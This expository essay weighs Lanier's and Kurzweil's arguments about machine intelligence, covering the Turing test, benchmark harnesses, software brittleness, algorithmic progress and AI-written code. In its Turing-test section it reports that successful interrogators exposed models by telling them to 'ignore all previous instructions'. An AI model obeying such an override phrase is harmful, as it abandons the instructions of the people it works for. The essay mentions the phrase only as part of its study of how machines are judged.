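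In 2010, Chalmers considered what would happen to a patient's experience if surgeons replaced her neurons one by one with artificial parts. It might vanish all at once when some particular neuron was replaced, but it would be odd if one cell in billions made so much difference. It might fade gradually, but then at some stage the patient would sincerely describe a vivid sunset while barely seeing anything, and would be badly wrong about her own mind although her reasoning was intact. Or it might stay the same throughout, which Chalmers thought most likely. Someone who believes that experience depends on living cells can accept the fading and say that the patient would be wrong. Because each part does the same job as the neuron it replaced, she would say the same things in all three cases, so her testimony cannot settle the matter.

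Uploading also raises a problem of personal identity. If technicians scan a brain without damaging it and run the result on a computer, the original person remains and will still die, even if the program is conscious and remembers being her. Gradually replacing parts of the brain avoids this, because there are never two people claiming to be the same patient. Chalmers therefore thought that someone who wanted to survive would do better to upload gradually.

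The value of a future full of machines depends on consciousness too. Suppose that in 2100 machines run the economy, make the discoveries and fill the solar system with their descendants, and no people are left. Someone might regard the machines as humanity's heirs, as Moravec did, if they have experiences, but if they have none, nobody is there to enjoy what they have made.

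## How people judge machine intelligence

People who expect machines to overtake humanity need some way to tell how intelligent machines are. The best-known method is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to convince her that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing proposed this game to replace the question of whether machines can think. He reasoned that people who cannot tell the two witnesses apart have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

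### Two explanations for a pass

Lanier thought Turing was wrong to assume that a machine could win only by becoming smarter or more like a person. He considered it "equally valid" to conclude that the person had become less intelligent and less human. A school may report more passes in mathematics because its pupils are better or because the exam is easier, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Similarly, a machine may pass the Turing test because it performs better or because its judges expect less.

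In 2000, Lanier wrote that a program would certainly win the Loebner Prize in the coming years. This annual competition offered a substantial sum to a program that could fool its judges into thinking it was human. He thought the contest distracted people from the "real, though miniature" Turing tests that machines already passed whenever someone put up with stupid software.

Lanier's main example was credit rating. Suppose a woman who is careful with money has never borrowed any, so a lender's program has no record of repayment and gives her a poor score. She takes out a loan she does not need and pays it back, and her score rises. The program now seems to have recognised a reliable borrower, but she was just as reliable before. She worked out what data it responds to and supplied them. Lanier said that when we do this, we "make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem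 smart".

Lanier's credit-rating example is a Turing test only in a loose sense, because nobody mistakes the program for a person. It does show that people can adapt to a machine without noticing that they are doing its work. But Lanier then claimed that there is "no epistemological difference" between artificial intelligence and the acceptance of badly designed software, meaning that we could never tell one from the other. His own example suggests that we can. He complained that people kept trusting credit ratings during an epidemic of personal bankruptcies, at a time of great prosperity and very low unemployment. Those bankruptcies are evidence of how well the programs predict who will repay, and that evidence does not depend on how clever the programs seem.

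Lanier also overstated what Turing had claimed. In his version, a machine that passes the test gains both the moral and the intellectual status of a person. Turing's game concerned thinking, and someone can accept it as a test of intelligence without believing that a machine that passes has rights or experiences.

Lanier said that readers could take his argument as an attack on the idea that computers will one day be sentient, but he preferred a more practical reading. He thought that people who believe in artificial intelligence are more likely to tolerate bad software, so it is useful not to believe in it. He blamed this belief for the features in Microsoft Word that guess what the user meant to type, which no Microsoft engineer he met could turn off completely on his computer. Someone could test this claim about programmers and their customers by comparing what believers and sceptics put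 up with, but Lanier offered only anecdotes. Even if disbelief in artificial intelligence is useful, it could still be false, so the practical argument gives no reason to think that machines are unintelligent.

### The dog show

Lanier's second argument concerns machines that are supposedly superior to people. Some of his colleagues believed that evolution increases some quality that is hard to define, perhaps complexity or organisation. People seem to have more of it than single-celled organisms, so the computer scientist Danny Hillis found it natural to wonder whether some future creature would have more still. Lanier leaned towards the view of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould that if evolution has any direction, it is towards greater variety.

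Lanier thought that even if Hillis was right, people would still have to decide whether the new beings were more advanced, and that they would do so by looking for human traits in them. He thought people already do this with their pets, and do it badly. He suggested that anyone who expected a superintelligence's arrival to be overwhelmingly obvious should visit a dog show, or a gathering of people who believe that aliens have abducted them.

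The comparison is partly right, since owners do credit their dogs with all sorts of thoughts, but careful observers can correct such mistakes. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, the horse began to fail. Pfungst did not need to understand what it is like to be a horse to discover that Hans had been watching for small movements that questioners made when he reached the right number.

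The dog show argument also gives no reason to expect mistakes in only one direction, since poor judges might see a superior mind where there is none or miss one that exists. Like the objection to the Turing test, it leaves open whether any machine is intelligent. Both arguments show that people's impressions are weak evidence, which matters a good deal if impressions are all we have.

### Kurzweil's reply and his bet

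Kurzweil answered that nobody had passed the Turing test. He had served on the Loebner committee until a political conflict led most of its members to resign. He called the contest a "narrow Turing test" because its conversations were confined to particular subjects, whereas Turing had imagined a conversation about anything. This corrects Lanier's description of the contest as an official Turing test, but it does not answer his main point, because the verdict in an unrestricted conversation would still depend on what the judge expects.

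Kurzweil had a better answer when he complained that sceptics stop counting an ability as artificial intelligence once a machine has it, and regard it as merely a useful technique. His examples included programs that read electrocardiograms and guided cruise missiles, work that once needed an attentive person. If he was right, people also raise their standards as machines improve, which is the opposite of what Lanier feared. The two complaints are compatible, since the same person might rearrange his finances to meet the criteria of a bank's program and also insist that a chess computer isn't really thinking.

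In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. If he wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours apiece by text message. That makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial, and a full session has at least three trials. The candidates may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

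- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking offers some protection against Lanier's problem. A judge with very low standards might call all four candidates human, which would satisfy the first condition, but she would still have to rank them. The rules also exclude people with machine-enhanced intelligence, so the judges cannot be much smarter than people were in 2001, but the rules do allow judges who have become less demanding since then.

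The bet was still open in April 2026, when its page listed both possible winners, and the final session is due in 2029. Kurzweil has turned down at least one early chance to claim victory. In 2014 the organisers of a London event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. The pose lowered the standard, because a judge who believed in the boy would forgive his poor English and his ignorance. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

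Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether a computer would pass under the rules of Kurzweil's bet, and in October 2025 forecasters put the chance at 85 per cent. Kurzweil expected a computer to pass by copying the brain, but if he wins, it may be by another method. The programs that now come closest to passing are large language models, which learn to produce language from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text.

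### Three-way conversations with language models

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested several of these models under conditions close to Turing's. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, then said which was which. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds.

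The researchers gave some models only brief instructions saying they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. They told other models to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot created in the 1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, whose criticisms of computing Dennett compared to Lanier's.

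A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. A rate of 50 per cent means that interrogators did no better than chance. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| Machine | Instructions | Win rate, five minutes | Win rate, fifteen minutes |
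|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | With persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% | Not tested |

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the manner it adopted. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same manner into the model. Their argument reasonably supports the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it does little to show that the test measures intelligence. A test of intelligence ought to have found a large gap between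 GPT-4.5 without the persona and ELIZA, but GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group of participants.

The pass mark for a Turing test is also a choice. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would deceive an average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 met that lower standard without being told to adopt a persona.

The interrogators rarely tested what Turing would have called intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of writing. The most successful interrogators typed something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Knowing a lot about language models did not help. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*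 that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

### Whether the judges had lowered their standards

ELIZA helps resolve Lanier's ambiguity because it has hardly changed in sixty years. If the interrogators had just become careless, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They did so in 23 per cent of the short games and 17 per cent of the long ones, yet they could not tell the best language models from people. Machines have therefore become much better at this game, and lower standards alone cannot explain the result.

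The person in the other conversation is also a safeguard. An easily satisfied interrogator will be satisfied with the human witness too, so low standards should push the result towards 50 per cent, not up to 73 per cent. Since a machine cannot literally be more human than a human, the higher figure must partly reflect what the interrogators expected people and machines to be like. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Others decided, often correctly, that a witness was human because it did not know something. In 1950, ignorance would have been a strange reason to think well of a witness. Standards have changed since then, but perhaps not by becoming lower.

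Lanier's other possibility, that the human being had become less human-like, is harder to exclude. The human witnesses were strangers exchanging short messages for a few minutes, with no reward for being convincing. In the median game, the two sides sent eight messages. People may have little chance to show what distinguishes them in such a conversation, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. The experiment cannot show whether people in 1950 would have made better witnesses or stricter judges. However, the researchers published the transcripts, so future judges can be tested on them. If judges in 2040 read the same conversations and are fooled more often, their standards will have fallen.

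People still disagree about what passing the Turing test would mean. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. Jones and Bergen's results count against the first position, because models that had failed passed once their manner was changed, but the results do not show that the models lack intelligence.

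### Answers that a computer can check

People can check some achievements without relying on anyone's impression. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 is right. A judge can often verify an answer she could never have found, so not every assessment is like judging a dog show.

Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. In the programming language Lean, a proof is written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes announcement, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

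Lower human standards cannot explain why a proof passes this check. A bored mathematician might accept a bad step because the prose around it sounds confident, but the checker ignores the prose. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, because an error in a definition can make a hard theorem easy to prove. They also decide whether the theorem was worth proving. Lanier's worry therefore still applies to how much a result impresses us, but no longer to whether it is correct.

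Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, show how quickly models have improved at mathematics. Its answers can be marked automatically, and its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

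These two scores come from different sets of problems. The first set had 50. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections could explain part of the rise, since a model can lose credit for correct answers when the answer key is wrong, but most of the rise must have had another cause. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of 2025 had solved every one of them without receiving credit, its true score would have been only about 47 per cent.

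Advance knowledge is another possible explanation. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, and Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that the company had access to many of the problems and solutions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on them, but the new theorems are stronger evidence than the test scores because nobody had the proofs in advance.

### One model with two scores

Even when a computer does the marking, people decide what to test and under what conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by playing. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one piece of test software and 99.9 per cent with another.

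This software, which engineers call a harness, passes each puzzle to the model, carries out its moves and determines how the model keeps track of what has happened. The lower score comes from a standard harness used for every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model sees during a long task.

Both scores are accurate. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing companies, while 99.9 per cent shows what OpenAI's model can do with the best available support. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the second score. The foundation did not claim that the model had reached general intelligence, and neither score could establish that, since a person can be excellent at puzzles but bad at running a business.

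The gap between the two scores is about 37 percentage points, almost exactly the gap that the persona made for GPT-4.5. In both cases people changed what surrounded the model, not the model itself. But interrogators' ideas of how a young person writes affected the GPT-4.5 result, while the puzzle scores depended only on whether the model solved the puzzles. The best model scored about half of one per cent when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, and within six months models had become far better at these puzzles with either harness.

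## Whether software improves with hardware

In 2000, Lanier expected chips to keep getting much faster, as they have, but he doubted that software would improve with them. He asked readers to judge this objection separately from his philosophy. He called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that people did not seem able to write much better programs as computers got much faster. He also saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs grew slower and more bloated until they used up the added capacity of new machines. He admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition, translation and large databases had all improved.

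Lanier asked whether programs are bad because people make mistakes or because software is difficult by nature. He wrote that if the forecasts of Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec have any credibility, this is the most important question about the future of mankind. He suspected that the difficulty lay in software itself, but claimed only "some metaphorical support" for the idea.

### Brittleness

Lanier's main explanation was that software is brittle, meaning it "breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a whole program. Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me*, traced this brittleness to protocols, the exact rules for what a piece of data means when it passes from one part of a program to another. If one part writes dates with the day first and another reads them with the month first, the third of April becomes the fourth of March, and the mistake carries into every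 later step.

Small programs have few such connections, and programmers can get them all right. Lanier thought this misled computer scientists, who learn on programs small enough to work as designed. He expected the trouble to become overwhelming as programs grew. In *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, on the programmers' news site Slashdot, Sky Lemon quoted his forecast that without a new approach, nobody would write programs bigger than about 10 million lines "no matter how fast our processors become".

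That forecast failed. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, passed 40 million lines in early 2025. Lanier could reply that much of this code is drivers for particular devices, and that any one computer uses only a fraction of it. But thousands of programmers keep those parts working together, which he thought would become impossible.

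Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing the programs that land airliners and monitor patients in intensive care. He knew of no crash that automatic landing software had caused. Lanier had written that getting computers to do complex tasks reliably, while keeping the programs easy to modify, is "essentially impossible", but he allowed that engineers can come close at great expense. Aircraft software fits that exception, because companies spend years testing it and change it reluctantly. Ordinary software still fails as Lanier described. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries.

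Lanier often contrasted software with living things. In *The Gory Antigora* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he wrote that a small change in DNA usually makes little or no difference to the creature. Natural selection can build on small improvements only if small changes have small effects. A small change to a program, by contrast, too often causes a crash from which the programmer learns nothing.

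Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, called this a "factual howler" in his *Reply to Lanier* in the same magazine. He argued that biology is brittle too, since changing a single letter in one of the homeobox genes, which lay out a fruit fly's body, can have drastic effects. He thought people overlook such failures because most of the victims die unseen in the womb.

Raymond showed that small genetic changes can be disastrous, but Lanier had not denied it. He put his claim more carefully in *Jaron's World*, his column for *Discover* magazine, where he said that a small change in DNA yields a small change in the creature "not always, but often enough" for gradual evolution. This is hard to dispute, since each of us is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had, and most do no noticeable harm. The deaths in the womb are also weaker evidence than Raymond suggested,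 because many early miscarriages involve a whole extra or missing chromosome, which is a very large change.

Lanier's account of software was the weaker half of the comparison, because programs tolerate random changes more often than his description suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2013), Eric Schulte and colleagues randomly changed 22 programs and found that over 30 per cent of the changes left a program passing all its tests. Tests can miss damage, so the share of harmless changes is probably lower.

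### Lock-in and slow layers

Brittleness leads to lock-in, the persistence of an early design because too much depends on it. Lanier's favourite example was the computer file. Into the 1980s, some prominent designers wanted computers to hold one large field of data without file boundaries, but Unix, Windows and the Macintosh adopted files. Lanier found it easier to imagine physicists giving up the photon in a hundred years than computer scientists giving up the file in a thousand. He also blamed programmers' habits. Planning ahead to spare future colleagues trouble is slow and expensive, and faster processors create pressure to release new versions quickly. Each programmer therefore tends to take a short cut that makes the next one's job harder.

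Raymond replied that files exist because people have to move information from place to place, and they end up moving it in named blocks of data. He called lock-in a myth, at least where companies are concerned. He argued that a monopolist that has run out of new customers must keep raising prices to satisfy investors, until leaving costs its customers less than staying. His example was TCP/IP, the public rules for sending data over the internet, which had displaced company-owned networking systems.

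His argument explains how a company can lose its dominance of a market, but Lanier was also talking about designs that nobody owns. TCP/IP is one example. In the 1990s, engineers agreed on IPv6 to replace its addressing system, which did not have enough addresses. In 2025, about half of Google's users still reached it through the old system. Lanier was right that a design can survive long after its shortcomings are plain. It is much less clear that this holds back progress in general, and Kurzweil pointed out that the internet had grown enormously on just such a complex infrastructure.

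Lanier argued that faster hardware would not be enough to make software intelligent. Software comes in layers, with slow-changing ones such as the operating system underneath and fast-changing ones such as web pages on top. Some of his colleagues hoped that a learning program in the top layer would become intelligent as computers improved under Moore's law. Lanier answered that in every known example, a layer that can change quickly can change only a little. Germs adapt to a new drug within years but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, a programmer could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, but it would look much like all the other applets.

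Human culture is a biological counterexample to the idea that a slow-changing lower layer holds back the layer above it. Over the last ten thousand years, human genes have changed only a little, but people have gone from gathering plants to splitting atoms. Computing now has a counterexample too. Language models mostly run on Linux, a descendant of the Unix that Lanier hated in the 1970s, and on that old foundation software has gone from applets to programs that prove new theorems. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so the lower layer affects the upper one's speed and convenience but hardly limits what it can do.

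### Larger problems

Lanier also argued that the problems grow as processors become more powerful. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files so he could search them by content. His new laptop was faster in every respect but had to run overnight to do the same job.

One of his explanations was mathematical. For many tasks, doubling the data more than doubles the work. Suppose a new computer is 100 times faster than the old one, and its owner's data have grown from a million items to 100 million. The table shows how long the new computer would take to process the larger data if the old one processed the smaller data in an hour.

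| How the work grows with *n* items | Example | Increase in work | Time on the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | Reading every item once | 100 times | 1 hour |
| In proportion to *n* log *n* | Sorting the items efficiently | 133 times | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| In proportion to *n*² | Comparing every item with every other | 10,000 times | 100 hours |

For some problems, the best known methods gain even less from faster hardware. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer 100 times faster can handle only six or seven more items in the same time.

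Indexing takes roughly the amount of work shown in the first or second row, so this explanation accounts for at most a small part of Lanier's delay. His better explanation is that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data to and from the disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much but its connection is only ten times faster, reading everything takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is. Lanier compared this to traffic backing up on a badly designed road.

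Kurzweil thought the complaint ignored what users get in return. He argued that they keep asking for more, so software always runs at the limit of what the hardware allows, and he invited Lanier to do a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. The index is evidence for his view, because by morning Lanier could search far more files than before. Lanier's related complaint that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress is better supported. In 2017 the programmer Dan Luu measured the delay on dozens of machines and found that an Apple IIe from 1983 displayed a typed letter in about 30 milliseconds, faster than any modern computer he tested.

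Programmers can also find a better method. For 100 million items, replacing a method from the table's last row with one from the middle row cuts the work by a factor of almost four million. Hardware that doubles in speed every eighteen months would need about 33 years to match that. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied how often such improvements happen in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They grouped algorithms into families, one for each problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of families had gained at least as much from better methods as from better hardware.

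Algorithms matter even more relative to hardware as problems grow. Thompson says in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* that with billions or trillions of data points, better algorithms matter substantially more than better hardware. Lanier had treated growing problems as a reason for pessimism, but better algorithms also help most on large problems. His claim that the core techniques had not kept up is therefore about half right. However, the study covers algorithms rather than whole programs, and a program with faster algorithms can still crash.

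### Evolution as a programmer

Lanier thought his opponents were relying on evolution to write the programs that people could not, and he wrote that "while I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code." Researchers had been trying this for more than a decade by making random changes to a population of programs, keeping those that did best on some test, and repeating the process many times. Lanier enjoyed taking part in this research and found some results impressive, but he saw nothing in it that would improve software in general.

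Lanier thought that evolution is brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategy. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that is better than any slight variation on it but worse than some very different design. Reaching the better design would mean passing through worse ones first, which is difficult for evolution because every intermediate stage has to survive. Lanier asked why evolution had produced marvellous feet, fins and claws but never the wheel. People did invent it, which suggested to him that human thought may involve something that began in evolution but that evolution cannot explain.

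Kurzweil agreed that a huge evolutionary algorithm would get stuck in this way, and did not propose to use one. But he disputed the example of the wheel, noting that some proteins contain wheel-like structures, that wheels are not much use without roads, and that evolution did eventually produce a species that makes both. His point about roads shows that the wheel is a poor example, since an animal with wheels would often be worse off. His point about humans making wheels doesn't help anyone who wants software soon, because evolution took billions of years to produce humans.

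AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the best-scoring programs and discards the rest, as earlier evolutionary systems did. Those systems changed programs at random, whereas in AlphaEvolve a language model trained on human code proposes the changes. The system found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Selection can therefore produce better algorithms when the changes are better than random guesses, which is close to what Lanier suspected about human thought.

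### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil cited speech-recognition programs as evidence that software had improved. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training, and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, and was far more accurate. Better programming was not the only cause of these large gains. Faster chips supplied the extra computation needed to search a vocabulary 100 times larger, and a company can charge much less for a program when it sells many more copies.

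Kurzweil also measured progress by his own experience. He wrote that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. Twelve people working for a year put in 144 months of labour, and four people working for three months put in 12, so productivity had risen about twelvefold. That would mean it had doubled about every seven years, close to his estimate of six.

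With this estimate, Kurzweil conceded much of Lanier's case by accepting that software was improving far more slowly than hardware. If hardware doubles every year, as Kurzweil claimed, it becomes about a billion times better over thirty years, while software productivity that doubles every six years grows only 32-fold. He was still optimistic because he thought engineers could copy the most important software from the brain instead of inventing it themselves.

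Ray Kurzweil argued that the brain's design is fairly simple. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he estimated that 23 million bytes of useful information remain, less than in Microsoft Word. The brain that grows from it has about 100 trillion connections, so he concluded that the genome does not list them but describes processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves as the person interacts with the world.

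The argument is good evidence that a short description can lead to a complicated mind, but it reveals little about how hard that description is to find. A safe's combination can be six digits long and still take a thief weeks to discover. A genome also works only inside a living cell, which does a great deal that those 23 million bytes do not specify.

Kurzweil expected to find the description by studying brains directly. Lloyd Watts's software models of hearing could already pick out one speaker in a noisy room, and Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2031. Neuroscience has progressed since then, but far too slowly for that date to remain plausible. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion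 in a human brain. Such a diagram shows how neurons are connected, but a model would also have to describe what those connections do.

### Trained networks

The great advance in software came from large neural networks that learned from data. Engineers start with a network of simple units joined by billions of adjustable numbers. To build a language model, they give the network a passage of text and have it estimate which word comes next. The training program then calculates whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have given the correct word a higher probability, and adjusts all the numbers a little accordingly. After training on trillions of words, the network can write essays and computer programs, and engineers don't use brain scans at any stage.

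Training avoids the weakness of blind evolution, which has to try a change to find out whether it helps. Training does depend on the smoothness that Lanier admired in DNA, because the calculation is useful only if a small change to the numbers makes a small difference to the answer. In practice, a network with billions of numbers seldom gets badly stuck in the local optima that both men had worried about, apparently because some combination of small changes nearly always still improves it.

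Kurzweil was wrong about the main route, but he correctly identified neural networks as an ingredient. He used them in his own work and described them as a way to build more complex systems "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". His argument about the genome also fits these networks rather well, because a short training program produces a vast network. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, contains 405 billion numbers set by training rather than by hand.

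In his 2003 essay, Lanier had already proposed that the parts of a large program should recognise patterns in one another instead of following exact protocols. Such a program would be "an ever better guesser instead of a perfect decoder", and would make frequent small errors instead of occasionally failing completely. He called the idea phenotropic software. In 1984 he had experimented with a system in which one window on the screen could operate another as a person would. AI agents now operate websites in much the same way, by looking at the page and clicking. Lanier didn't predict large language models, but they are closer to what he proposed than to the software he criticised.

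Language models have largely overcome one kind of brittleness. A misspelt name can stop an ordinary program, but a chatbot usually answers a misspelt question just as well. However, a system that guesses can be wrong without giving any sign of it, whereas everybody notices a crash. Small changes can still matter. Giving GPT-4.5 different instructions halved its win rate in the Turing test. Lanier also complained in 2000 that researchers no longer cared how their evolved programs worked, and people only partly understand how today's networks work.

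### Whether better hardware produced better software

Lanier said his opponents believed, among other things, that Moore's law would make software better as well as faster. Researchers can partly test this by measuring how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If that amount falls from year to year, people have found better methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the computation *F* that went into training it:

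*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from extra computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that the same company had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate it halves in less than five months, compared with the eighteen months in Lanier's version of Moore's law.

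The figure is very uncertain. The researchers had enough data to estimate *k* for only three families of models, all from Meta, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. They also had to treat ability as a single number, although some models are better at programming and others at interpreting images. The central estimate still fits the overall trend, in which leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale, and roughly 0.3 of those points would have come from better methods with no extra computation.

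Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that software does not improve independently of hardware. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. Others from published research might add another factor of ten, which still leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

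Most of the missing gain depended on model size. The largest single advance was replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, and the gap kept widening. By extending this trend to the much larger models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, both of which matter more in bigger models. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest test model had only 29 million adjustable numbers.

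If they are right, progress in software did depend on hardware, because the Transformer would have been a minor improvement if it had run on the computers of 2000. Robin Hanson had suggested more generally on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that researchers can't explore most of them until computers are good enough. He predicted that methods suited to doing many calculations at once would keep improving, since hardware for this was still improving quickly. The Transformer's success fits his prediction, because it can learn from all the words in a text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time.

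Lanier's opponents were therefore closer to the truth about this than he allowed, but better hardware was not enough by itself. He had seen no evidence that Moore's law could outpace software's problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the Transformer was such an achievement. Moore's law also did not supply most of the extra computation. The amount used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, while doubling every eighteen months gives annual growth of only a factor of 1.6. Much of the difference came from companies spending more money on chips.

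### Code that machines write

Language models now write ordinary software too. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its programs in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and made the measurement itself. The figure also doesn't measure how much guidance engineers gave, since a line counts as Claude's whether an engineer asked for "a faster search" or described every step.

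In July 2026, a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or system. The port is good evidence against the strongest form of lock-in, because a large body of old code is much less of an obstacle if a company can replace it in a fortnight. But porting is easier to check than most programming, since the old program shows what the new one should do. A fast port also does not change the habits of everyone who uses the old design.

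Someone also has to check the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study from July 2026, followed a company that had set out to double its developers' output. Developers there submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it goes into the program. Over the period studied, AI came to write about 90 per cent of these requests.

| Measure | Before | After |
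|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. Quality did not obviously collapse, since the share of accepted changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people undo only the mistakes they notice, and they were now looking at a smaller share of the code. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same people.

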